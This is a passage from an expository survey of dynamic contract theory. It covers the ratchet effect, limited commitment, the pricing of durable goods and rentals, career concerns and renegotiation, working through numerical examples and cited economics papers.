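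Suppose there is no commitment and the seller sets a rent above 6 that only a high-value buyer will accept. A buyer who accepts reveals the high value and pays 10 from then on. A buyer who refuses appears to have the low value and pays 6, which saves a high-value buyer 4 in every later year. If only one more year remains, that saving is worth 3.6 today, so a high-value buyer will accept a rent of up to 6.4. If two more years remain, it is worth 6.84, and the rent would have to fall to 3.16. But a low-value buyer would also accept that rent, then use the "take the money and run" strategy again by refusing to pay 10 the next year.

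The seller can therefore separate the two buyers completely only if δ + δ² + …, summed over the remaining years, is at most 1. This condition doesn't depend on the buyers' valuations. If the relationship has no last year, complete separation is impossible for any δ above one half.

Getting the high-value buyer to accept only some of the time doesn't help in this example, because a buyer who refuses still gets several years of low rent. In a ten-year relationship, the rent is 6 for the first eight years, 6.4 in the ninth, and either 10 or 6 in the tenth. Hart and Tirole found this pattern for two valuations, and Schmidt extended it in 1993 to any finite number. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) summarizes these results as showing that the seller charges the lowest price in all but a fixed number of final rounds, however long the relationship lasts.

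The seller does better by selling the machine outright. In a three-year version, the seller can ask 20.26 in the first year. A low-value buyer refuses, because three years' use is worth only 16.26 to them, and buys the remaining two years' use for 11.40 the next year. A high-value buyer who waited for that lower price would gain 6.84, discounted to the first year, which is the same as their gain from buying immediately. The seller could not give a renter this much for revealing a high value, because a low-value renter would take the discount and leave. A low-value buyer can't take the discount for one year and then leave, because the sale price covers all three years.

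| Arrangement | Discounted revenue, three years | Discounted revenue, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 21.7 | 52.1 |
| Sale without commitment | 18.3 | 41.1 |
| Rental without commitment | 18.1 | 39.9 |
| Low rent every year | 16.3 | 39.1 |

Selling and renting each bring in only 2 more than the low rent would, and a seller who rents doesn't receive the extra 2 until the second-to-last year. The lower price that everyone expects later limits what a seller of durable goods can charge now. According to the Coase conjecture, if the seller can change the price very quickly, the first price falls almost to the lowest valuation.

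Liang's lecture notes, also titled *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, explain how the ranking depends on whether the seller recognizes returning buyers. If the seller doesn't recognize them, renting earns the full-commitment profit even without commitment, because refusing today's rent can't get a buyer a lower rent tomorrow. Anonymity doesn't help someone selling a durable good. If the seller does recognize buyers, a long-term rental contract that can be renegotiated earns the same as a sale.

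These comparisons assume that both sides are equally patient. A seller who is more patient than the buyer can gain by giving up revenue now to learn more about the buyer. *Dynamic adverse selection with a patient seller* (Beccuti and Möller, 2018) finds that such a seller does best by offering renters a choice between certain delivery and delivery by lottery, and that renting then leads to more learning than selling. In *Screening by mode of trade* (Beccuti and Möller, 2021), future trade may also fall through. The seller can then gain by selling to high-value buyers and renting to low-value ones, because this separates them without excluding anyone in the first period.

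Devanur and colleagues show how much a seller gains from being able to promise never to raise the price after a purchase. Suppose the buyer's value for a day's supply of fish is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With full commitment, the seller charges ½ and earns ¼ a day on average, or 250 over 1,000 days. Without commitment, total revenue stays below a fixed amount however many days there are. With only the promise not to raise the price, revenue over n days is about √(n/2), or roughly 22 over 1,000 days. A buyer who accepts a price keeps the right to it, much like the buyer of a durable good. Devanur and colleagues prove that the seller's problem is equivalent to selling a durable good when there is no last day.

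### When output should depend on the type

Both buyers should have the machine every year, so a low rent only transfers money from the seller to the buyer. In an employment relationship, however, workers with different costs should produce different amounts, and an employer that never learns their costs can't assign the right amount to each. *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) studies an employment relationship of this kind with no fixed end.

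Each year, the firm in the model offers a menu of one-year contracts, each specifying a payment for a given output. The worker picks one or rejects them all, which ends the relationship for good. The worker's cost per unit is either low or high and never changes, and output has an upper limit.

We can put the employer from the two-year example into this setting, with unit costs of 1 or 2 and output capped at 5. If the employer knew the worker's costs, it would earn 7 a year from a low-cost worker producing 4 units, or 3.5 a year from a high-cost worker producing 3 units.

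With two years, separation required first-year outputs to differ by at least 3δ. With no last year, a low-cost worker who hides can earn the surplus of 3 every year, so the condition becomes

q_L − q_H ≥ 3(δ + δ² + …) = 3δ/(1 − δ).

Since outputs can differ by at most 5 units, the employer cannot separate the types while keeping both employed if δ is above 5/8. At δ = 0.9, separation would require outputs to differ by 27 units. In general, the limit on δ is 1/(1 + s), where s is the high-cost worker's efficient output as a share of the maximum output, here 3/5.

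At lower values of δ, the employer can learn the worker's costs without losing the worker. Suppose δ is 0.5 and both types are equally likely. In the first year, the employer can offer to pay either 10 for 4.5 units or 4 for 1.5 units. Low-cost workers are just willing to take the first offer, and high-cost workers are just willing to refuse it. From the second year on, the employer buys the efficient amount and leaves the worker no surplus. It earns 2.375 in the first year and 5.25 a year on average after that. After discounting, this equals a steady 3.81 a year, compared with 4 under full commitment and 3.5 if the employer never learned the worker's costs.

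The firm sometimes does better by screening workers gradually. Each year it offers two contracts. High-cost workers always take the one meant for them, while low-cost workers choose at random between the two. The firm then either learns that a worker has low costs or becomes more confident that the worker's costs are high. Gradual screening can reduce what the firm pays for this information, because a low-cost worker who takes the high-cost contract this year will face the same choice again and may expect less surplus than if the firm had become certain that the worker's costs were high.

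To find the best way of doing this, Gerardi and Maestri first work out the firm's profit when it can only make one offer to both types, hire low-cost workers alone, or separate everyone at once. They then allow one round of partial separation before that choice, then another, until a further round adds nothing, which happens after a finite number of rounds. If δ is below 1/4 in our example, the output gap needed for separation is smaller than the one unit by which the efficient outputs already differ, and the firm always eventually learns the worker's costs. At higher values of δ, it may choose not to learn them. With δ at 0.5, the firm makes one offer to both types forever if the probability of low costs is below a quarter. If low costs are likely enough at the start, the firm skips partial separation and makes an offer that only low-cost workers accept. As δ approaches zero, its profit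 approaches the full-commitment level.

### What a patient employer does

Once δ exceeds 5/8, two simple policies remain open to our employer. It can offer everyone 7 for 3 units every year, learn nothing, and earn 3.5. Or it can offer 5 for 4 units, which high-cost workers reject, and earn 7 if the worker has low costs. If p is the probability of low costs, the second policy earns 7p on average, so it is better when

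p > 3.5/7 = 0.5.

Gerardi and Maestri prove that, as δ approaches 1, every equilibrium approaches one of these two policies. Below the threshold, the employer makes the same offer forever, and above it, high-cost workers leave almost at once. At exactly 0.5, the value in our two-year example, either policy or a mixture is possible. The table shows average yearly profits.

| Probability of low costs | Full commitment | One offer to both types | Low-cost workers only |
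|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 1.40 |
| 0.4 | 3.83 | 3.50 | 2.80 |
| 0.6 | 4.25 | 3.50 | 4.20 |
| 0.8 | 5.60 | 3.50 | 5.60 |

The employer can guarantee itself the larger of the last two figures in any equilibrium by sticking to the policy. Surprisingly, a patient employer can't do noticeably better. We have ruled out complete separation with both types employed, but the employer might try something subtler, such as contracts that both types accept with different probabilities, so that its belief shifts without reaching certainty.

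For beliefs above 0.5, the proof starts with p above about 0.61, where even an employer with full commitment would hire only low-cost workers, so an employer without it does the same. Suppose p is slightly lower, and that a worker who accepts a certain contract would raise the employer's belief above 0.61. A low-cost worker who accepts it can expect almost no surplus afterwards. If the employer also plans to keep high-cost workers for a long time, a low-cost worker would rather pretend to be one of them, unless the contract includes a large payment up front. But then high-cost workers would take the payment and quit. So the employer can't keep high-cost workers for long, and it is better off losing them at once. Gerardi and Maestri repeat this step for lower and lower beliefs down to 0.5, where keeping everyone becomes just as profitable.

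When p is below 0.5, a different temptation keeps the employer from learning: a low-cost worker wants to pass as a high-cost one. Suppose p is 0.4, and there is a 20 percent chance that the employer's belief will eventually rise to 0.5 and that it will then hire only low-cost workers. By Bayes' rule, this switch is more likely when costs really are low. Its probability is 25 percent for a low-cost worker and about 17 percent for a high-cost one. A low-cost worker loses a surplus of 3 a year when the switch comes. They can reduce the risk to 17 percent by always choosing as a high-cost worker would, and a patient worker will do so. The switch therefore can't have a substantial probability.

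Both outcomes waste output. When the employer makes one offer to everyone, a low-cost worker produces 3 units instead of 4, which loses 0.5 a year. When it hires only low-cost workers, it loses the 3.5 a year that a high-cost worker would have added. Full commitment also wastes some output, because the employer asks high-cost workers for too little. But when the probability that a worker is low-cost is between 0.5 and 0.61, an employer with full commitment would keep both types, while one without it drives high-cost workers away. With hidden effort, patience eliminated the loss. Here, greater patience makes it harder for the employer to learn a worker's type, because low-cost workers care more about the future surplus they would lose by revealing it.

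### If the worker can refuse and stay

In the models so far, a worker who rejected every offer left permanently, so an employer that knew the worker's costs could pay the bare minimum. In practice, someone who turns down a poor offer may get a better one later. Gerardi and Maestri show that allowing later offers changes the result completely.

Suppose a low-cost worker has revealed their costs in return for being paid 7 a year to produce 4 units, although they would do it for 5. In the equilibrium that Gerardi and Maestri construct, an employer that cuts the pay to 5 the next year may get one year of work at that price, but from then on the worker holds out for almost the full value of the output, which is 12. A patient employer therefore prefers to keep paying 7. After a pay cut, the employer gives in to the worker's demand because the worker will refuse anything less, and the worker refuses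 because accepting a poor offer at that point would lead both sides to expect pay of barely more than 5.

Low-cost workers can then reveal their costs safely, and the employer can use nearly the same menu every year as it would under full commitment. If the employer is patient enough, its profit can come arbitrarily close to the full-commitment profit. The same threats also support many other outcomes, including some that leave the employer very little. If both sides are patient enough, they can keep using any menu forever as long as it gives each type a reason to be honest and leaves both sides with a positive surplus whichever type the worker is. Rehiring therefore makes good outcomes possible but does not guarantee them, because each outcome depends on what the two sides expect to happen after a refusal.

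### Controlling what the principal learns

The revelation principle depends on full commitment. It lets an employer consider only menus from which each type chooses honestly. With short-term contracts, an employer that offered such a menu with a different option for each type would know every worker's costs after one year and set the next year's terms accordingly. Considering only these menus would rule out schemes in which workers reveal their costs gradually.

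*Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2001) shows that a weaker form of the revelation principle holds when the principal cannot fully commit. The principal can still ask the agent to report its type, and telling the truth can still be one of the agent's best choices, but the agent may not always choose it. In Freixas and colleagues' model, for example, the productive firm hides its productivity with some probability. The result applies only to a single agent with a finite number of possible types. It also covers only arrangements in which the principal earns as much as possible given what the agent gets, and over an infinite horizon this restriction can exclude the principal's best equilibrium.

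Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, restore honest reporting by hiding the agent's report from the principal. The agent reports to the mechanism, which then produces the terms for the current period and a public message. The principal sees only the terms and the message.

For example, suppose low and high costs are equally likely. The mechanism always assigns contract A to a worker who reports high costs, and assigns A or B with equal chance to a worker who reports low costs. Everyone reports truthfully, but the employer learns only part of the truth. After B, the employer knows that costs are low, and after A, the probability of low costs is 0.25/0.75, or one third. The mechanism does the randomizing that the low-cost worker would otherwise have to do. This also gives the employer more freedom, because a worker would randomize only if A and B were equally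 good for them, while the mechanism can assign A even if the worker strictly prefers B, since the worker cannot pick B directly.

Doval and Skreta prove that the public message never needs to be anything but the principal's new belief about the agent's type. The current terms can then depend on the report only through that belief, with a lottery if necessary. Any equilibrium outcome that the principal could reach with a more complicated mechanism of this kind is also available with one that meets three conditions:

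- The agent is willing to take part.
- The agent is willing to tell the truth.
- The principal's possible new beliefs average out to its old one.

In the example, the new belief is ⅓ with probability ¾ and 1 with probability ¼, which averages ½ as required. The principal must also be willing to offer the mechanism each period, given its current belief. The theorem covers an infinite horizon and, in an extended version, a continuum of types.

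The principal must still commit to leaving the private report unread. This is a weaker commitment than fixing next year's terms, but it can be valuable. Doval and Skreta consider a seller who has two periods to sell a durable good to a buyer whose valuation can lie anywhere in a range. Skreta showed in 2006 that a posted price is best if the seller sees the buyer's choices. A seller who can limit what they see earns strictly more by combining posted prices with a form of rationing.

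The record must therefore include the principal's belief as well as the promised payoff. Gerardi and Maestri describe their equilibrium using both, and in our example the belief determines which payoffs the employer can promise. An employer with full commitment could promise a low-cost worker any future surplus it was able to deliver, but without commitment it can promise only what it will later want to pay. In Gerardi and Maestri's equilibrium for δ above 5/8, a low-cost worker can expect a surplus of 3 a year if the employer's belief is below 0.5 and nothing if it is above. At exactly 0.5, the employer is indifferent between its two policies, so it can randomize between them to deliver any expected surplus from 0 to 3 a year.

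## When neither side knows how hard the job is

In the models so far, the worker knew something from the start that the employer didn't. But when a factory installs a new machine, neither side may know how much a diligent worker can produce with it. Both learn from the results, and the employer adjusts the pay as it learns. Workers then have a reason to hold back even if they started with no private information, because a worker who shirks knows how little effort went into the results and the employer doesn't.

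### How shirking misleads the employer

Suppose a job is equally likely to be easy or hard, and its difficulty never changes. Each year the worker either works or shirks, and then succeeds or fails. The table shows the chance of success in each case, using probabilities from a numerical example in *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018).

| | Easy job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|
| Worker works | 3/4 | 1/2 |
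| Worker shirks | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The employer expects the worker to work and sees only the result. After a failure, it puts the probability that the job is easy at

(½ × ¼)/(½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3.

A worker who shirked knows that this was partly to blame for the failure, and puts the probability at

(½ × ½)/(½ × ½ + ½ × ¾) = 2/5.

After a success, the employer puts the probability that the job is easy at 3/5, while the shirker puts it at 2/3, because succeeding without effort is a strong sign of an easy job. The shirker is more optimistic than the employer by 1/15 after either a success or a failure.

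A worker who shirks gains from this difference the next year. Suppose effort lowers utility by 15, the employer can commit only to the current year's terms, and the worker's utility is measured relative to the best alternative job. Effort raises the chance of success by ¼, so to make it worthwhile, utility from pay must be 60 higher after a success than after a failure. After a first-year failure, the employer thinks that a worker who makes an effort will succeed with probability 7/12. It therefore offers utility of 40 for a success and −20 for a failure, expecting the average of 15 to just cover the effort. The shirker knows that the chance of success is 3/5, so he expects an average of 16 and gains a surplus of 1. After a first-year success, the terms are 36 and −24, and the surplus is again 1.

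Shirking in the first year therefore saves the worker 15 immediately and gains him another 1 the next year, so the employer has to raise the first-year gap from 60 to 64. The larger gap exposes the worker to more risk, which the employer has to pay for. Bhaskar and Mailath show that the same thing happens whenever the results that suggest an easy job also suggest effort, as long as the worker's alternatives don't depend much on what the employer learns.

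### Why long jobs need stronger incentives

Learning weakens this problem in a long job, because the two sides eventually find out how hard the job is and their beliefs converge. In the example, if a shirker works from then on, the difference in beliefs shrinks by about 6 percent, on average, in the second year. But in a three-year job, the employer must also raise the second-year gap above 60 to stop the worker from shirking that year, and a larger gap makes optimism more valuable. After a first-year failure, the shirker's surplus is about 1.06 in the second year and 0.94 in the third, for a total of 2.

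Without discounting, these two effects cancel exactly in this example, so each additional year raises the first-year gap by 4. The gap is 96 in a ten-year job and 120 in a sixteen-year job. If the cost of risk rises with the square of the gap, motivating the worker in the first year costs four times as much in the sixteen-year job as in a one-year job. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap levels off at 96, but this limit rises without bound as the worker becomes more patient.

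An easier job can affect the results in the same way as more effort, and always does when there are only two possible results. Bhaskar and Mailath prove that in this case the gain from shirking grows at least in proportion to the time left. The expected wage then grows at least as fast, and exponentially if utility is logarithmic. The output the employer gains from a year's effort does not grow with the length of the job, so in a long enough job the employer does best not to ask for effort every year, even if effort would be worth paying for in a one-year job. If the length of the job is fixed and the two sides are almost certain how hard it is, asking for effort every year can still be best.

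It is harder to say in which years the employer should not ask for effort. A shirker earns a surplus only in years when the employer asks for effort, so the employer can pay less for effort now if no one will ask for it in a later year. Bhaskar and Mailath computed an example in which a different employer hires the worker each year and cares only about that year's profit. When the job had a 65 percent chance of being easy, the first employer asked for effort if the job would last one, two or four years, but not if it would last three or five.

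### Why the employer can't ask for moderate effort

Now suppose the worker can choose any effort from 0 to 1, and each chance of success rises steadily with effort from the bottom row of the table to the top. The employer asks for an effort of ½. A worker who does slightly less is again more optimistic than the employer, by 1/16 of the missing effort. If next year's gap is 64, this optimism raises next year's surplus by 1 per unit of effort withheld. To deter slacking, the employer must set first-year pay so that, at an effort of ½, another unit of effort earns the worker at least 1 more than it costs.

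With such strong incentives, however, the worker gains by doing more than ½. The employer then thinks the job is easier than it is and offers terms for next year that are not worth accepting. But the worker can quit and so loses nothing. This resembles the "take the money and run" strategy, although here the worker had no private information at the start.

Bhaskar (2014), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, proves that under these conditions the employer cannot induce any first-year effort strictly between the minimum and the maximum. The employer can still induce either extreme, because the worker can then deviate in only one direction. The result holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk and pays a fee to keep the output, because with one-year contracts next year's fee will depend on how easy the job looks. Selling the worker the output of both years in advance solves the problem.

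Asking the worker to randomize effort doesn't necessarily help, because the highest effort level in the mixture can create the same problem. Bhaskar and Roketskiy (2023), in *The ratchet effect*, give conditions under which an employer can induce random effort, and show that a profit-maximizing mixture exists under these conditions.

The difficulty arises because the employer sets second-year pay at the point where the worker is indifferent between staying and quitting, so even slight pessimism makes the worker quit. Bhaskar finds several changes that can make moderate effort possible again if the cost of effort rises steeply enough:

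- Both sides commit to a two-year contract, so the worker can't quit.
- The employer always pays well above what the worker could get elsewhere.
- A floor under pay leaves the worker a surplus.
- The worker's alternative job is uncertain and only the worker learns how good it is. Slightly worse terms then make quitting only slightly more likely. The uncertainty has to be large for this to work.

When pay has a floor, the ratchet effect can even reverse. In three examples, Bhaskar computed the first-year effort an employer would choose for a patient worker and for one who ignores the future.

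| Where effort raises the chance of success more | Effort, patient worker | Effort, worker who ignores the future |
|---|---|---|
| The same in both jobs | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| In the hard job | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| In the easy job | 0.81 | 0.63 |

In the last example, an employer that thinks the job is easy asks for more effort in the second year, which leaves the worker a larger surplus. The worker therefore works harder in the first year to make the job look easy.

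### When the worker wants to look able

Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, first presented in 1982, studies workers who work hard to improve their reputation. At first, nobody knows a worker's ability, including the worker. Employers compete for workers and pay each one what they expect that worker to produce. Good results raise employers' estimate of a worker's ability, which raises next year's wage, so the worker makes an effort even without a bonus. This motive, which economists call career concerns, weakens over a career as employers become surer of the worker's ability.

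Employers in both models learn from the same kind of evidence, but what they learn affects the worker's alternatives differently. Other firms have reason to offer the operator of a new machine more if the operator turns out to be talented, but not if the machine turns out to be easy to use. Bhaskar and Mailath allow for both cases by setting the worker's outside utility equal to Λ times the employer's estimate of the probability that the job is easy, or that the worker is able.

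Shirking in the two-year example lowers the employer's average estimate from 0.5 to 0.433, which costs the worker Λ/15 in outside opportunities. The overall gain from shirking in the second year is therefore

1 − Λ/15.

The worker wants to look worse than they are if Λ is below 15, which is the ratchet effect, and better than they are if Λ is above 15, as in Holmstrom's model. With Λ at 45, the first-year gap can fall from 60 to 52, and with Λ at 240, a flat first-year wage is enough.

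### Comparing one worker with another

An employer can also learn about a job by watching someone else do a similar one. In a single year, such comparisons reduce risk, because the employer can avoid penalizing a worker for bad luck that affected everyone. *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* (Meyer and Vickers, 1997) shows that over several years comparisons can strengthen or weaken incentives, because they change how much each worker's output affects the employer's beliefs.

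For example, suppose output is the sum of effort, the ease of the job and luck, where ease and luck are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. An employer that sees one worker produce an extra unit attributes half of it to an easy job. If next year's bonus is 60 percent of output, the employer can then cut next year's fixed pay by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The table shows how this cut changes if the employer also sees a second worker's output and the bonus stays at 60 percent. The last column shows the effect on a worker with career concerns, for whom ability replaces ease and pay equals the market's estimate of ability.

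| What the employer sees | Rise in its estimate per extra unit | Ratchet effect: loss next year | Career concerns: gain next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker's output | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Also the output of a worker with the same luck | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Also the output of a worker with an equally easy job, or equal ability | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

If two workers share the same luck, such as the weather, comparing them removes much of the noise, so each worker's own output becomes a better guide to how hard the job is. This makes the ratchet effect worse but strengthens career concerns. If they use identical new machines, the employer can learn about one worker's machine from the other's output, so a worker who holds back has less influence on next year's terms. This weakens both the ratchet effect and career concerns.

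### Long-term contracts when both sides are learning

Full commitment does not stop workers from trying to influence the employer's beliefs. *Dynamic contracts when the agent's quality is unknown* (Prat and Jovanovic 2014) studies a risk-averse worker whose quality is fixed but unknown to both sides. The employer does better to judge each year's output against what it has come to expect, because this insures the worker against the risk of turning out to have low quality. If the employer promised never to revise its expectations, the worker would bear that risk. But when expectations can change, a worker who shirks lowers them, which makes later output look better than it should.

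Prat and Jovanovic use the continuous-time method. Let β_t be the rise in the worker's promised utility for each unit of surprise at time t, when the contract ends at T and the discount rate is r. The worker is willing to make a moderate effort only if

β_t − E_t[ ∫ₜᵀ e^(−r(s−t)) β_s/(k + s) ds ] = the marginal disutility of effort.

Here k is the number of years of output that would give the two sides as much information as they had at the start. An extra unit of output today raises the employer's estimate of quality at a later time s by 1/(k + s), which makes every later surprise smaller. The integral adds up the worker's resulting losses.

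Suppose the contract lasts 20 years, there is no discounting, k is 5 and the marginal disutility of effort is always 1. If the worker's quality were known, β would be 1 throughout. If it is unknown, the smallest β that keeps the worker working is 5 at the start, 1.67 after ten years and 1 at the end. Incentives are strongest at the start because a single result then has the most influence on beliefs and the most time to matter. The starting β grows in proportion to the length of the contract, as it does with short-term contracts.

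Uncertainty about quality therefore weakens incentives under full commitment, whereas in Holmstrom's model it is the reason people work. An earlier version, Prat and Jovanovic (2010), *Dynamic Incentive Contracts Under Parameter Uncertainty*, concludes that commitment is more valuable when the two sides know the worker's quality more precisely.

Promised utility alone no longer summarizes the history, because the employer also has to track how much the worker could gain by misleading it. In He, Wei and colleagues' *Optimal Long-Term Contracting with Learning*, this second number is an information rent equal to the discounted sum of future incentives. It plays much the same role as the derivative in Kapicka's method for persistent private information. The worker's effort depends on the current incentive minus this rent. With exponential utility, the promise separates from the rest of the problem,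 and the rent is the only number the employer needs to find the best contract.

A strong incentive in year ten makes shirking more tempting in each of the nine years before it, while a strong incentive in year one has no earlier years to affect. He et al. find that the best contract therefore asks for more effort early and less later. Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's linear contract, it also strengthens incentives after good results, because the worker is then better off and values extra pay less, so any gain from having misled the employer is worth less.

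The employer can also limit the rent by ending the relationship sooner. DeMarzo and Sannikov (2017), in *Learning, Termination, and Payout Policy in Dynamic Incentive Contracts*, study a firm whose investors and manager both learn from its output how profitable it will be. A manager who shirks makes the firm look less profitable and can benefit from this for as long as it keeps operating. When a young firm performs badly, the best contract permanently raises the profitability below which investors close it. A mature firm has a fixed threshold and pays smooth dividends, adjusting its financial reserves when earnings differ from expectations. If profitability depends only on the manager's own ability, which the manager could use elsewhere, the best contract is a simple share of the equity.

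## Arrangements that weaken the ratchet effect

A worker can safely reveal low costs without full commitment from the employer, as long as the employer can't use the information against that worker or would lose too much by doing so. Contracts, rival employers, future recruits and the worker's own colleagues can each provide this protection.

### Contracts that change only by consent

Take the two-year example again, in which the employer values q units of output at 5q − q²/2, the worker's unit cost is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the worker gives up 1 a year in earnings elsewhere. Suppose the employer can now sign a two-year contract that is open to renegotiation. With δ = 0.9, its best menu is:

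| Worker | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 7 for 4 units | 8 for 4 units |
| High-cost | 5 for 2 units | 7 for 3 units |

A low-cost worker earns a surplus of 2 and then 3, exactly what they could get by posing as high-cost. A high-cost worker who took the low-cost contract would lose money in both years.

With full commitment, high-cost workers would make only 2 units in the second year too, and the low-cost worker's surplus would stay at 2. Here, low-cost workers foresee that the two sides would renegotiate the 2 units up to 3. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) point out in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that courts rarely interfere when both parties want to rewrite a contract. The employer earns 7.38 over the two years, compared with 7.60 under full commitment and 7.31 with short-term contracts.

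If the second year stands for a longer future and δ is 2, the employer prefers to learn less. Under its best terms, low-cost workers reveal their costs only 38 percent of the time. The employer therefore remains unsure about anyone who took the high-cost contract, so it does not raise second-year output all the way to 3. Laffont and Tirole solved for the equilibrium in two-period procurement and linked it to the problem of a monopolist selling several units of a durable good. Raising a high-cost worker's output after the first year is like cutting the price for buyers who have held out.

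Renegotiable contracts that always extend only one year ahead can match this result, but they can't match full commitment. Salanie and Rey give three reasons why contracts for the current year alone may do worse: they can't spread pay over time, they create the ratchet effect, and the employer will later want to pay different rents from those that are best to promise in advance.

### When the two sides can renegotiate often

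In *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture* (Strulovici 2016), the two sides can keep negotiating before they carry out a contract. In each round, the principal proposes new terms, and the agent either accepts them or keeps the existing agreement. With probability η, the talks then break down and the last agreement takes effect. If η is 1, the first offer is final and the principal has full commitment. As η approaches zero, every equilibrium approaches the same outcome, in which the two types of agent choose different contracts and both contracts are efficient.

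In the example, the worker is eventually paid either 7 for 3 units or 8 for 4 units, regardless of how likely low costs are. The employer can't stick to a plan to ask high-cost workers for less when it could propose something better a moment later. It therefore offers almost efficient terms at the start, and little renegotiation follows. Strulovici warns that rare renegotiation doesn't show that renegotiating is difficult.

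In *Dynamic contracting under adverse selection and renegotiation*, Maestri (2017) finds the same tendency when the parties trade every period under long-term contracts. As the parties become more patient, the seller loses the ability to extract rent by distorting what low-valuation buyers get.

Efficiency is not always good for the employer. If 40 percent of workers have low costs, the efficient menu earns 3.70 a year on average, compared with 3.83 under full commitment and 3.50 for a patient employer with one-year contracts. If 80 percent have low costs, the efficient menu earns 3.90, while an employer that makes one low offer and never deals again with workers who refuse it earns 5.60. But an employer that can always return with a better offer can't credibly make only the low one.

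### Renegotiation when effort is hidden

Allowing a contract to change only by mutual consent protects a worker's rent, but it can destroy incentives for effort. In the first hidden-effort example, the worker got 121 after a success and 36 after a failure, at an average cost of 104. After the worker has made the effort but before anyone knows the result, a flat payment of 100 would give the worker the same expected utility and save the employer 4 on average. Both sides would agree to the change, but a worker who expects it has no reason to make the effort.

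*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) shows that the principal can't guarantee high effort in this situation. The agent works hard only some of the time, so the principal no longer knows whether a flat payment would reward work or slacking. The best contract lets the agent choose between safe and risky pay after choosing effort, and an agent who slacked takes the safe option.

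Persistent private information makes it harder even to define which contracts survive renegotiation. *Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Persistent States* (Strulovici, 2022) studies Williams's model, in which an agent with exponential utility privately observes a changing income. A contract fails Strulovici's test if both sides would at some point prefer the terms it sets at another point, after adjusting for any difference in income. This test is less demanding than comparing the contract with every possible alternative, because there might be no contract that passes that stricter test.

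Truthful contracts that pass the test differ only in how sensitive the agent's promised utility is to reported income. The principal no longer needs to keep a separate record of what an agent who lied in the past would get. These are the contracts that a constant tax on savings can implement. Under them, an agent who has misreported does best by correcting the report immediately. The optimal sensitivity is higher when income is more persistent and lower when the parties are more patient.

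An earlier version, *Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Moral Hazard and Persistent Private Information* (Strulovici, 2011), adds hidden effort and finds that the principal can lose when effort becomes easier for the agent. The agent then works more to raise their promised utility, which is expensive for the principal to deliver. The principal responds by making promised utility less sensitive to reports, but this weakens the agent's reason to report income truthfully.

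### Rival employers and later recruits

An employer can exploit what it knows about a worker only if the worker has no better offer elsewhere. Suppose that in the second year of the example, other firms with the same use for output compete for experienced workers. They will pay the full value of what a worker produces, which is 12 for 4 units or 10.5 for 3. A low-cost worker then earns a second-year surplus of 7 whatever the first employer has learned, and so has no reason to hide the low cost in the first year.

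The rival firms don't need to know the worker's costs, because they can offer every worker the same choice. *The Ratchet Effect, the Market for Senior Workers, and Intertemporal Commitment* likewise finds that a market for older workers eliminates the ratchet effect even if the first employer doesn't share its information.

*The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers* (Kanemoto and Macleod, 1992) shows that competition for older workers makes efficient piece rates possible, but only if low costs come from the worker's own skill rather than from an easy job. Gibbons (1987), by contrast, found that piece rates are inefficient when the firm can't observe how difficult the job is. Kanemoto and Macleod suggest that this difference may be why piece rates are common in farm work and sales but less so in manufacturing.

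Soviet managers lacked this protection because the state was the only employer. Roland and Sekkat argue in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market* that a sizeable private sector would make the government's promises to its managers credible, because managers could leave for other jobs and would have a reason to build a reputation.

Competition has the opposite effect in *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect* (Carmichael and MacLeod, 2000), which examines when piece-rate workers will share ideas that raise output. In a competitive environment, firms inevitably cut the rate and workers keep their ideas to themselves, but some firms in less competitive settings can win their workers' cooperation. This result is probably compatible with the previous one. Skilled workers take their skills with them when they change jobs, but a firm that has seen a better technique can keep using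 it after its inventor leaves. The firm's wish to hear more ideas, from this worker or later ones, is what protects the inventor. If competition has removed the profit from those ideas, the firm loses nothing by cutting the rate.

### Promises to many workers at once

If an employer with only one worker breaks a promise, the worker can do little except quit. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), in *Turning the Ratchet*, study an employer with a very large number of workers, each with permanently low or high costs. The employer can commit only to the current year's contracts, but every worker sees how it treats the others. If it breaks a promise to anyone, the low-cost workers who have not yet revealed that their costs are low never will.

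Each year the employer offers one contract to all workers who have not revealed their costs. It also invites some of the low-cost ones to come forward, in return for a promised series of better contracts. Let S_L and S_H be the yearly surplus from a low-cost and a high-cost worker at their efficient outputs, and let R be the share of the workforce that has already come forward. The employer keeps its promises only if its average yearly profit from doing so is at least

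R × S_L + (1 − R) × S_H.

The employer could earn this by breaking its promises, taking the whole surplus from the workers it has identified as low-cost and treating everyone else as high-cost. The formula assumes that low-cost workers make up less than S_H/S_L of the workforce, because otherwise the employer might earn more by hiring only them.

Low-cost workers have to reveal their costs gradually. If there were a last group to do so, the employer would have nothing more to learn after it and would stop paying what it owed. That group would expect this and stay silent, and so would the group before it. But every low-cost worker does reveal their costs eventually. If some never did, the employer could earn more by using the same contracts with proportionally more workers revealing their costs each year.

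If the high cost in the example is 3 instead of 2 and 10 percent of workers have low costs, the efficient contract for a high-cost worker pays 7 for 2 units and earns the employer 1. A low-cost worker who takes this contract by pretending to have high costs gets a surplus of 4 a year, so revealing low costs must be worth as much.

The employer wants to pay this surplus early, because it can't break a promise it has already fulfilled. But it can't pay everything at once, because high-cost workers would take the money and quit. For q units, it can pay at most what they cost a high-cost worker, 3q + 1, which leaves a low-cost worker a surplus of 2q. The employer therefore asks for more than the efficient 4 units, to fit more surplus into each year. At 4.5 units, the pay is 14.5 and the surplus is 9. With δ = 0.95, between 11 and 12 years of this are worth as much as a surplus of 4 a year forever.

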